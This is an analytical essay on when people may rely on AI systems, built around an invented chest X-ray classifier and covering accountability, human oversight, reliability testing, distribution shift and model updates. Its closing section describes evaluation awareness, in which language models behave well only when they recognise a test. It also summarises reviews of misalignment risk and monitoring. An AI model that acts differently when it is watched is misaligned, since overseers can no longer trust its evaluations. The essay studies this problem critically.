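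Staff in Allegheny County often know that parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly out of spite, and that the tool tends to treat each new report as a sign of greater danger. But this knowledge helps a family only if staff are allowed to act on it, and they aren't when a high score makes an investigation mandatory. The family also can't learn from a reliability score whom to complain to. Dorsch and Deroy show that the machine doesn't have to be a moral agent, but the people who use it still have to answer for what they do.

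### Two reasons to want accountability

Accountability might matter because it makes errors rarer. A supervisor who expects to have to explain a missed collapse may look harder, and a vendor that expects to pay for one may test more thoroughly. If so, reliabilists have their own reason to want accountability, since it would be another cause of true beliefs.

Accountability might also matter regardless of its effect on errors. Imagine two hospitals that miss collapsed lungs at the same rate. The first investigates each miss, tells the patient what happened and compensates her. Managers at the second reply that the AI system performed within its specification, and close the file. A reliabilist has no grounds for saying that doctors' beliefs are better justified at the first hospital. Yet patients at the second can also complain about how it responded to the miss, and they could still do so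 if it halved its error rate.

Only the first of these reasons depends on evidence, and the most direct evidence comes from aviation. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than the others. In an earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, telling the pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

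The medical studies of supervision provide little evidence about what difference accountability makes. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than they would be at work. The MASAI trial compared two ways of reading mammograms but did not vary whether radiologists had to answer for their mistakes. Peters plausibly suggests that developers may become complacent if we deny that they are fully responsible for opaque systems, but he gives no data.

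Accountability can also make a supervisor worse if it covers only some of her errors. Suppose the hospital blames her for missed collapses but never for false alarms. She becomes more suspicious of every output and corrects 60 per cent of the original system's errors instead of 50 per cent, but wrongly overrides 4 per cent of its correct outputs instead of 2 per cent. If she reviews all 10,000 films, she now corrects 300 errors and introduces 380. Accuracy falls from 95.6 to 94.2 per cent, which is lower than the AI achieves alone. Patients are worse off even if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, because she prevents only one more miss and 49 more false alarms than before, while introducing 190 more errors.

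### Blame without control

The two reasons can also justify holding different people accountable. If the aim is to reduce errors, the hospital should hold accountable whoever can prevent them, and often that isn't the supervisor. The vendor chose the training data, and managers set the threshold for a flag and the number of films she reads in an hour.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its builders. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control panel light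 showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

Suppose the invented hospital gives its supervisor four hours to review 680 flags, about 21 seconds each. If she dismisses a correct flag and the patient dies, her name will be on the record. Blaming her would serve neither purpose of accountability, because it would not make the next supervisor any faster and would give the patient's family the wrong explanation.

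Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that official policies encourage this. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight described. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. Under his proposal, the public could then review and reject the plan.

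Later trials, especially in breast screening, suggest that Green was too pessimistic about what well-organised supervision can achieve. But they support his view of where the burden of proof should lie, since the researchers tested the whole arrangement instead of recommending it just because it included a human.

### What a supervisor needs

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. She may lack the expertise, evidence, time or authority, or her employer may reward her for agreeing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to say what real oversight involves. Its framework grew out of a seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

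Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and divide it into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. An X-ray supervisor who sees only a flag lacks the relevant information. If a warning about an untested X-ray machine appears in small grey type, she has the information but may not notice it. If she notices the warning but takes it for a routine message, she has misinterpreted it. These failures need different remedies, and more training would help mainly with the last.

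To intervene, a supervisor needs the skill, authority and willingness to act, and an available action whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A doctor may have formal permission to override a flag, but the hospital makes that authority hard to use if she must fill in a long form and telephone a manager each time.

The framework also divides oversight among several people. In its example of software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans, a radiologist corrects individual results, while a clinical safety officer watches for patterns across many patients. A committee can restrict the software to certain groups of patients, and a senior clinician can suspend it. Dividing the work makes recurring errors easier to discover, but it can leave nobody responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that the system's two official overseers might each leave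 a problem to the other.

The framework was also applied to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises showed that it helps people find gaps in a plan, but did not show that following it reduces harm.

To test whether its supervision is real, a hospital can plant known errors among the ordinary cases and record how many the reviewer finds, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend. This directly measures *c* in the joint-accuracy model. They also recommend recording how long she spends on each case and whether her objections ever change the outcome. Counting overrides is not enough because, as they point out, a reviewer may approve nearly everything either because the system is good or because she has stopped looking. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time, even a perfect supervisor has about a 37 per cent chance of approving all of the next 100 outputs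 (0.99¹⁰⁰).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under the 2024 text, an AI that reads X-rays would normally count as high-risk because EU law treats it as a medical device that an independent body must assess. Article 14 requires the provider, here the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the hospital.

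| What the supervisor needs | Vendor's duty under Article 14 | Hospital's duty under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Enable her to understand the system's capacities and limits | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Information | Enable her to notice anomalies and interpret outputs correctly | Monitor the system as the vendor instructs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
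| Time | None stated | Provide "necessary support", which may or may not include time |
| Power | Enable her to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system | Give her the necessary authority, and suspend the system if it appears to present a risk |

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border work.

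Under the 2024 text of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses that it lists individually, such as hiring and credit scoring, were to start applying on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Which date applies to a particular hospital depends on the final amendment, so the hospital should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

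The Act avoids one form of the moral crumple zone because its fines for breaching these duties fall on providers and deployers, not on the individual supervisor. The fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Other laws determine who compensates an injured patient, and under those laws a doctor may still be the easiest person to blame.

Green's criticism applies to part of Article 14. The vendor must enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, but warnings do not reliably prevent it. A hospital could train its supervisor, give her a stop button and put a notice about automation bias on her screen, and she might still catch very few errors. Neither article requires the hospital to measure how many she catches.

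## How much testing a reliability claim needs

To learn how often its AI system or its supervisor is wrong, the hospital has to count errors on films whose correct diagnosis it knows. Hospitals can rarely be sure that these test films come from the same mix of patients and machines as the films the system will read in use. Even when they do, it takes a great many films to support a claim of high reliability.

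### The rule of three

A system that misses no collapsed lungs in a test may still have a miss rate above zero, because it may have been lucky. If its true miss rate is *p* and the test contains *n* independent films of collapsed lungs, the probability of no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

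Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 60 times without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above about 5 per cent.

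The bound is called a 95 per cent bound because a system with a higher miss rate would get through the test without a miss less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that this particular system's miss rate is below the bound may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test.

To show that the X-ray system misses fewer than 1 per cent of collapsed lungs, the hospital needs about 300 films of collapsed lungs without a miss. Only 2 per cent of its films show one, so it must collect about 15,000 films. To make the same claim about children, it needs about 300 films of children with collapsed lungs, again without a miss. If one patient in twenty is a child, and the condition is equally common among children, that means collecting about 300,000 films.

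The test also fails many good systems. A system that misses only 0.5 per cent of collapsed lungs, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 films without a miss. The hospital can allow for a miss or two by using a larger test. To support the same claim, it needs about 470 films of collapsed lungs if the system misses one, and about 630 if it misses two.

### When the test finds errors

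The invented system missed 10 of 200 collapsed lungs, so the best estimate of its miss rate is 5 per cent. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The simplest formula for a 95 per cent interval, where *p* is now the observed rate, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives 2.0 to 8.0 per cent, but the formula is inaccurate when there are few errors. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 2.7 to 9.0 per cent. The table uses Wilson's method for all three rates that the hospital can calculate from its 10,000 films.

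| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs missed | 10 of 200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Other films wrongly flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| Flags that are correct | 190 of 680 | 27.9% | 24.7% to 31.4% |

The test gives a precise estimate of the false alarm rate because it includes so many healthy patients. Misses do more harm, but the hospital's estimate of the miss rate is much less precise. To estimate that rate to within one percentage point, it would need about 1,800 films of collapsed lungs, which would require roughly 90,000 films in all.

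Results for small groups are weaker still. If one patient in twenty is a child, about ten of the 200 collapsed lungs are children's. Even if the system finds all ten, its miss rate for children could be as high as 26 per cent. (The rule of three would give 30 per cent, but it is only approximate for so few films.)

### Very low failure rates

Some industries require failure rates far below 1 per cent. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

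Testing cannot show that software meets an extremely strict reliability requirement. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run it for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before they could expect one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

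Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a period without failures. If you begin with no useful information about a program and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, you should give it an even chance of surviving another 1,000. You would need to see it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of surviving a billion more.

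Repairing faults as they appear helps, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which the estimated average time to the next failure increased about 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time increased almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent errors first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can be confident in the repair.

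A hospital can test an X-ray system on years of stored films quickly, because the system receives far fewer inputs than flight software, which may process ten a second throughout a flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day in use, and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would fall to 1.3 years. But they pointed out that someone has to check whether each answer is right. For an X-ray system, this means establishing a diagnosis for every film, which takes far longer than running the software.

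Another approach is to design the safeguards around the software so that it doesn't need to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance for nuclear power, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. They had to get the rest of the required safety from separate mechanisms. By the rule of three, demonstrating even that rate would take 30,000 demands without a failure. A hospital takes the same approach to false alarms when it confirms a flag with a CT scan before inserting a chest tube, though the scan doesn't help a patient whose X-ray the system wrongly cleared.

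### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do at least as well, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

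That is the most favourable case. If the cars' true death rate was 20 per cent below the human rate, a company would need to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate for reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

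When they wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The second figure works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. Three is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably at least 85 per cent. An independent study over about 50 million of these miles, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.)

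This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people, but the evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just show that the cars were no worse. Waymo's headline figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show how many deaths there were.

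Kalra and Paddock were right that this evidence would have to come largely from public use. But their figure of 11 billion miles is for demonstrating a modest improvement, and a company can demonstrate a very large one over far fewer miles. Waymo's results also show that when the worst kind of harm is too rare to measure, it is useful to measure a more common kind, as long as the two tend to rise and fall together.

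The calculation assumes that the car and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A company that keeps improving its software and entering new cities builds its record on a series of slightly different systems. If a new version is worse, hundreds of millions of good miles by earlier versions could hide the change for some time.

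### Errors in the reference diagnosis

In the example so far, the hospital knows the correct diagnosis for every test film. In practice, it compares the system's diagnoses with a reference, such as a radiologist's reading, which can also be wrong. When a condition is rare, even a few wrong reference diagnoses can badly distort the results.

Suppose the radiologist who supplies the reference mislabels 1 per cent of the films that show a collapsed lung and 1 per cent of those that don't. She correctly labels 198 of the 200 collapsed lungs, but also labels 98 of the 9,800 other films as collapsed lungs. A third of the 296 films on her list therefore show no collapsed lung. If her errors are unrelated to the system's, the system will flag about 193 of the 296. Its measured sensitivity will be 65 per cent, although its true sensitivity is 95 per cent. A perfect system tested against the same list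 would have a measured sensitivity of 67 per cent.

Errors that the reference shares with the system have the opposite effect. If the radiologist overlooks the same ten small collapses as the system but gets everything else right, her list will contain 190 collapsed lungs, all of which the system flagged, so its measured sensitivity will be 100 per cent. This could easily happen if she saw the system's output before writing her report.

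The hospital could give CT scans only to patients whose films the radiologist and the system read differently. If their errors are unrelated, the two disagree about some 590 of the 10,000 films. Scanning those patients would bring the measured sensitivity back to about 95 per cent, for a small fraction of the cost of scanning everyone. But it would not detect the ten collapses that both overlooked, because they agreed on those films.

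Scanning only the flagged patients is worse, since it cannot reveal any misses. To find them, the hospital would have to scan some of the 9,320 patients whose films the system cleared, and only about one in 900 of them has a collapsed lung. If it scanned 1,000 of them at random and found no collapse, the miss rate among cleared films could still be as high as 0.3 per cent by the rule of three, or 28 misses in total. With 190 collapses correctly flagged, the system's sensitivity could then be as low as 87 per cent. The scans would also expose 1,000 patients to radiation, nearly all of them without a collapsed lung. The hospital may therefore have to rely partly on later follow-up, which can overlook small collapses that heal without treatment.

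### Errors the AI and the supervisor share

Testing the AI and the supervisor separately might cost less than testing them together, but multiplying their miss rates gives the pair's miss rate only if their errors are independent. This means that the supervisor is no more likely than usual to miss a collapsed lung that the AI has missed. The AI misses 5 per cent of collapsed lungs. Suppose the supervisor misses 10 per cent when she reads films without it, and that the pair misses a collapse only when both of them do. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.5 per cent, or one collapse in 200.

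Some films are hard for everyone, so that is unlikely. Say 20 of the 200 collapses are small and 180 are large.

| | Small collapses (20) | Large collapses (180) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the AI | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Missed by the supervisor | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Missed by both | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The AI misses half of the 20 small collapses, and the supervisor misses 80 per cent of them. Their errors are independent within this group, so they both miss 40 per cent, or eight films. The pair therefore misses 4 per cent of all collapsed lungs, eight times the rate found by multiplying their overall miss rates. In the joint-accuracy model, she corrects only two of the AI's ten misses, although she finds 90 per cent of collapsed lungs on her own.

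Software engineers encountered this problem when they tried to make programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separate teams can make similar mistakes, and that even versions written independently tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Still, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini say in *Modelling software design diversity* that there is clear evidence that extra versions make a system more reliable than a single version would be.

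Unlike a second program, a supervisor usually sees the AI's answer, and automation bias can then make her miss errors she would have caught unaided. Testing her alone would not reveal this effect, so the hospital has to test her and the AI together, in the way they will work in practice.

Such a test takes a long time with ordinary films. The hospital might need about 96 of the AI's misses to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that the supervisor catches. The AI produces only ten misses in every 10,000 films, so collecting 96 would take about 96,000 films. Planting known errors among her ordinary cases is much quicker, but the planted films must be as hard as the ones the AI misses. If they all show large collapses, the supervisor in the table will appear to catch almost everything.

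### What prior evidence can save

A hospital usually has some information about a system before testing it. The vendor may have tested an earlier version thoroughly, or engineers may have analysed the design. Bayesian statisticians express such evidence as a prior probability, then update it with new test results.

For example, an earlier version of the X-ray system missed only 0.1 per cent of collapsed lungs in very large tests. The vendor has now updated it. The hospital thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the new version is just as good and a 10 per cent chance that the update broke something, raising the miss rate to 5 per cent. If the new version then finds all of 60 collapsed lungs, the hospital can be fairly confident in it with a fifth of the 300 films, because the probability that it is broken falls from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

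The reduction in testing depends on the assumptions. If a broken version would miss only 2 per cent of collapsed lungs, the same result leaves a 3.4 per cent chance that the system is broken. If the update affected only children's X-rays, perhaps just three of the 60 could reveal the problem. The hospital also has to justify the 90 per cent figure. Engineers can often do this for a bridge or an engine by changing one part and testing it thoroughly, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small change to software can make it worse. Retraining a neural network is harder to treat as a small change, since it can alter every setting at once.

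A vendor's history with other products is limited evidence that a new one will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. If you begin with no view of how often the method succeeds, they put the probability of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

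Analyzing the design can sometimes replace testing for a particular kind of error. Engineers might prove, for instance, that the software always attaches a result to the right patient's record. But a proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Nobody has a formal description of every way a collapsed lung can look on a film, so such a proof cannot replace tests of the network's readings.

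Prior evidence also cannot make up for testing that falls far short of what a reliability claim needs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours but will test it for only a thousand. They must already believe the chance is almost even before the test begins.

Ignoring prior evidence to be cautious can also be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the upper 95 per cent bound as the best estimate may backfire when people base decisions on it, and recommends being "candid" instead of "conservative". If one system missed none of 300 collapsed lungs and another missed 32 of 5,000, the upper bounds on their miss rates would be about 1 per cent and 0.9 per cent, so a hospital that compared only the bounds would choose the second system. Yet the first probably has the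 lower miss rate, unless the hospital had reason to doubt it before the test.

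## Whether test results hold in use

A hospital that has tested its X-ray system on thousands of films knows roughly how often the system errs on films like those. But next year's films may come from new machines and different patients, and the vendor may have changed the software by then.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it handles in use. Hatherley (2025) describes several causes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same patient information reaches the system in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring a different pattern of illness. A celebrity may reveal that she has a rare condition, leading many more people to ask doctors to test them for it.

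A hospital can correct for some shifts. In the earlier example, the X-ray system found all of the large collapses and half of the small ones. If *w* is the share of collapses that are small,

sensitivity = *w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 100%

When one collapse in ten is small, these two rates give an overall rate of 95 per cent. In a clinic where half the collapses are small, they give 75 per cent, and the hospital can work this out without testing any new films. The calculation requires that someone has recorded the size of each collapse and that the two rates stay the same. If a new X-ray machine makes the edge of the lung harder to see, the system may start missing large collapses too, and the hospital cannot tell from the old results how many.

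### The Epic sepsis models

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Researchers then ran external validations, which are tests on patients from places that played no part in building the model. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUC, the measure Wu and Zhang used for their face classifier, ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in these tests, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

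Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that one reason for the poor results was the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent skill may have come from the suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to warn.

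Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed it in use at four US health systems, across 227,091 hospital visits. For each health system, they found the cutoff score that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of them | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
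|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures held up fairly well. Wong and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the new version's accuracy did not come only from information about what doctors had already ordered.

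Even so, hospitals could not safely have copied each other's settings. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases at Michigan, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would have raised more false alarms at Emory. Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, so the 60 per cent figure from Wong and colleagues excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These were 30 per cent of sepsis patients at Michigan. If you count them as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent.

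### Shortcut learning

External validation can also expose a system that gets right answers for bad reasons. In *shortcut learning*, a model learns to use features that accompany the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives the patient's position and text on the film as examples, and adds that more data does not necessarily help.

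In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that AI systems reported to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays relied on irrelevant features instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. The way developers had collected the X-rays made this very likely. As *Machine Learning and Knowledge* explains, X-rays of infected patients came from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, and the two differed in how much space appeared above the patients' shoulders. A model could therefore score well by recognising which collection an X-ray came from.

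The invented X-ray system could have a similar fault. Doctors often take another film after inserting a chest tube, to see whether the treatment worked. Suppose 160 of the hospital's 200 films of collapsed lungs show a tube, and the system finds all 160 by detecting the tube. It finds 30 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is still 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent, but it is only 75 per cent for untreated patients, the ones the doctor in the emergency department needs help with.

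Researchers can check a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that respond to a single irrelevant feature, such as image sharpness. Such a model should be unable to tell infected patients from uninfected ones, so if it can, the data contain a shortcut. The method works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. It found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in one open collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

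DeGrave and colleagues warn that even external validation cannot guarantee that a system is responding to the disease, because a shortcut may still work in the new hospital. If that hospital also X-rays most patients after inserting a tube, a system that detects the tube instead of the disease will do well there too.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* argues that beliefs based on a shortcut could be justified without being knowledge, even if the shortcut works everywhere, which might satisfy a reliabilist. Someone who happens to look at a clock stopped at 8:14 when it is 8:14 has a true belief but does not know the time. Her belief could easily have been wrong, and many philosophers think that knowledge rules this out, a condition they call *safety*. On this argument, people should trust an algorithm without further inquiry only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

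That seems too strict for medicine. A doctor who orders a scan because of a flag that is right 28 per cent of the time does not know that her patient has a collapsed lung, but she is still right to order it. A reliabilist can also explain much of what is wrong with shortcuts without appealing to knowledge. If reliability is a propensity, as Durán holds, it depends on what would happen in somewhat different circumstances, and a system that relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs would do badly on untreated patients.

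### When an update changes the answers

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the system on newer data, but Hatherley argues that this causes new problems. He imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a similar patient and gets a different one. The same could happen on a single day if she worked at two hospitals that had each adjusted the system to their own patients, as all four health systems did with Epic's second model.

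A user cannot assume that an updated model's answer is better than the earlier version's. New training data sometimes make a model less accurate, and even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where experts cannot tell, by inspecting a system, why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

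An update can make a system more accurate but its errors harder for users to catch. Users learn from experience when to rely on a system, and Hatherley cites evidence that updates can make this knowledge obsolete, so that people and AI together do much worse until the users have adjusted. Suppose an update corrects 250 of the X-ray system's 500 errors but introduces 150 new ones, which raises its accuracy from 95 to 96 per cent. The supervisor still catches half of the 250 old errors that remain, but she has no experience of the new kind and catches only a fifth of those, so she catches 155 errors out of 400. If she still wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs, she and the system together get 9,563 of the 10,000 films right, which is three more than before the update, while the system alone gets 100 more right.

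Human experts also change their advice, and doctors follow guidelines that committees revise for reasons the doctors may never learn. Hatherley accepts that such changes can do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent unexplained changes to the rules on protective equipment left many doctors confused and distrustful. But he thinks AI updates are more worrying, because an expert can answer questions about why her advice has changed, small updates can drastically change a model's outputs, and one system can influence millions of decisions. The first reason seems the strongest, though doctors can't question a printed guideline either.

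Hatherley considers several remedies and finds none complete. Ordinary explanation methods describe only the current version. Developers could create methods that compare two versions, but the results would still be approximations and might falsely reassure users. They could issue a card with each update listing what had changed, but a doctor could not learn from it why the answer for one patient was different. They could also favour updates that keep outputs consistent with the earlier version, but an update cannot correct errors without changing some outputs.

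For a reliabilist, the doctor doesn't have to know why an output changed, as long as the process she now uses is reliable. But after an update, the hospital has to test that process again, including her part in it. Hatherley rightly points out that it isn't enough to show that the new version is more accurate when tested without her.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

Hatherley also thinks that disagreements between doctors and AI expose a gap in computational reliabilism. Suppose a specialist recommends one treatment and the system recommends another. A reliabilist would apparently tell her to follow whichever is more reliable, but often nobody knows which that is. The answer may also depend on which cases are counted. The system might do better across the whole population and the specialist better with local patients or a particular disease, and Hatherley sees no obvious reason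 to prefer one of these comparisons.

He is right that the theory cannot settle such a disagreement without outside evidence, but this doesn't make it false. If the system is in fact more reliable for patients like this one, a belief the doctor forms by following it would be externally justified. It would not be internally justified, because the doctor could give no good reason for following the system.

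A doctor may be able to act well without knowing whether she or an AI system is more reliable. Suppose a badly injured patient comes from a group in which 20 per cent have a collapsed lung. The system flags a collapsed lung on the X-ray, but the doctor sees nothing wrong. One of them has a sensitivity and specificity of 95 per cent and the other has 90 per cent for both, but nobody knows which is which, and their errors are independent. The patient has about a 35 per cent chance of a collapsed lung if the system is the better reader, and about an 11 per cent chance if the doctor is. Either chance is high enough to justify a CT scan but too low to justify a chest tube, and the scan should show whether the lung has collapsed.

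Hatherley's own example is harder to check, because no scan can show which of two treatments would have worked better for a patient who received only one.

### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. This text may include the questions that people later use to test the models, along with the answers. A model can then get those questions right by reproducing text it has already processed. If a share *k* of the questions has leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on new questions is *a*, then

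test score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *a*

A model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would score 72 per cent on a test if 30 per cent of the questions had leaked into its training data and it answered all of those correctly. A hospital that chose a model by its score on a published medical exam could easily find it less accurate in use. Testers can reduce the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private, or check for it by rewording old questions and seeing whether the score drops.

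A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and fully control pollution only during them. A language model can develop this behavior without anyone programming it, because test cases are often tidier than real ones and training can produce a model that responds to the difference. Running more of these tests doesn't help, since a model could behave well in 10,000 obvious tests and badly on a hospital ward.

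The risk that test results won't hold in use is most serious in tests for harmful behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in a safety evaluation because their training had improved or because they recognised the test.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

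Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, but listed as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

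METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

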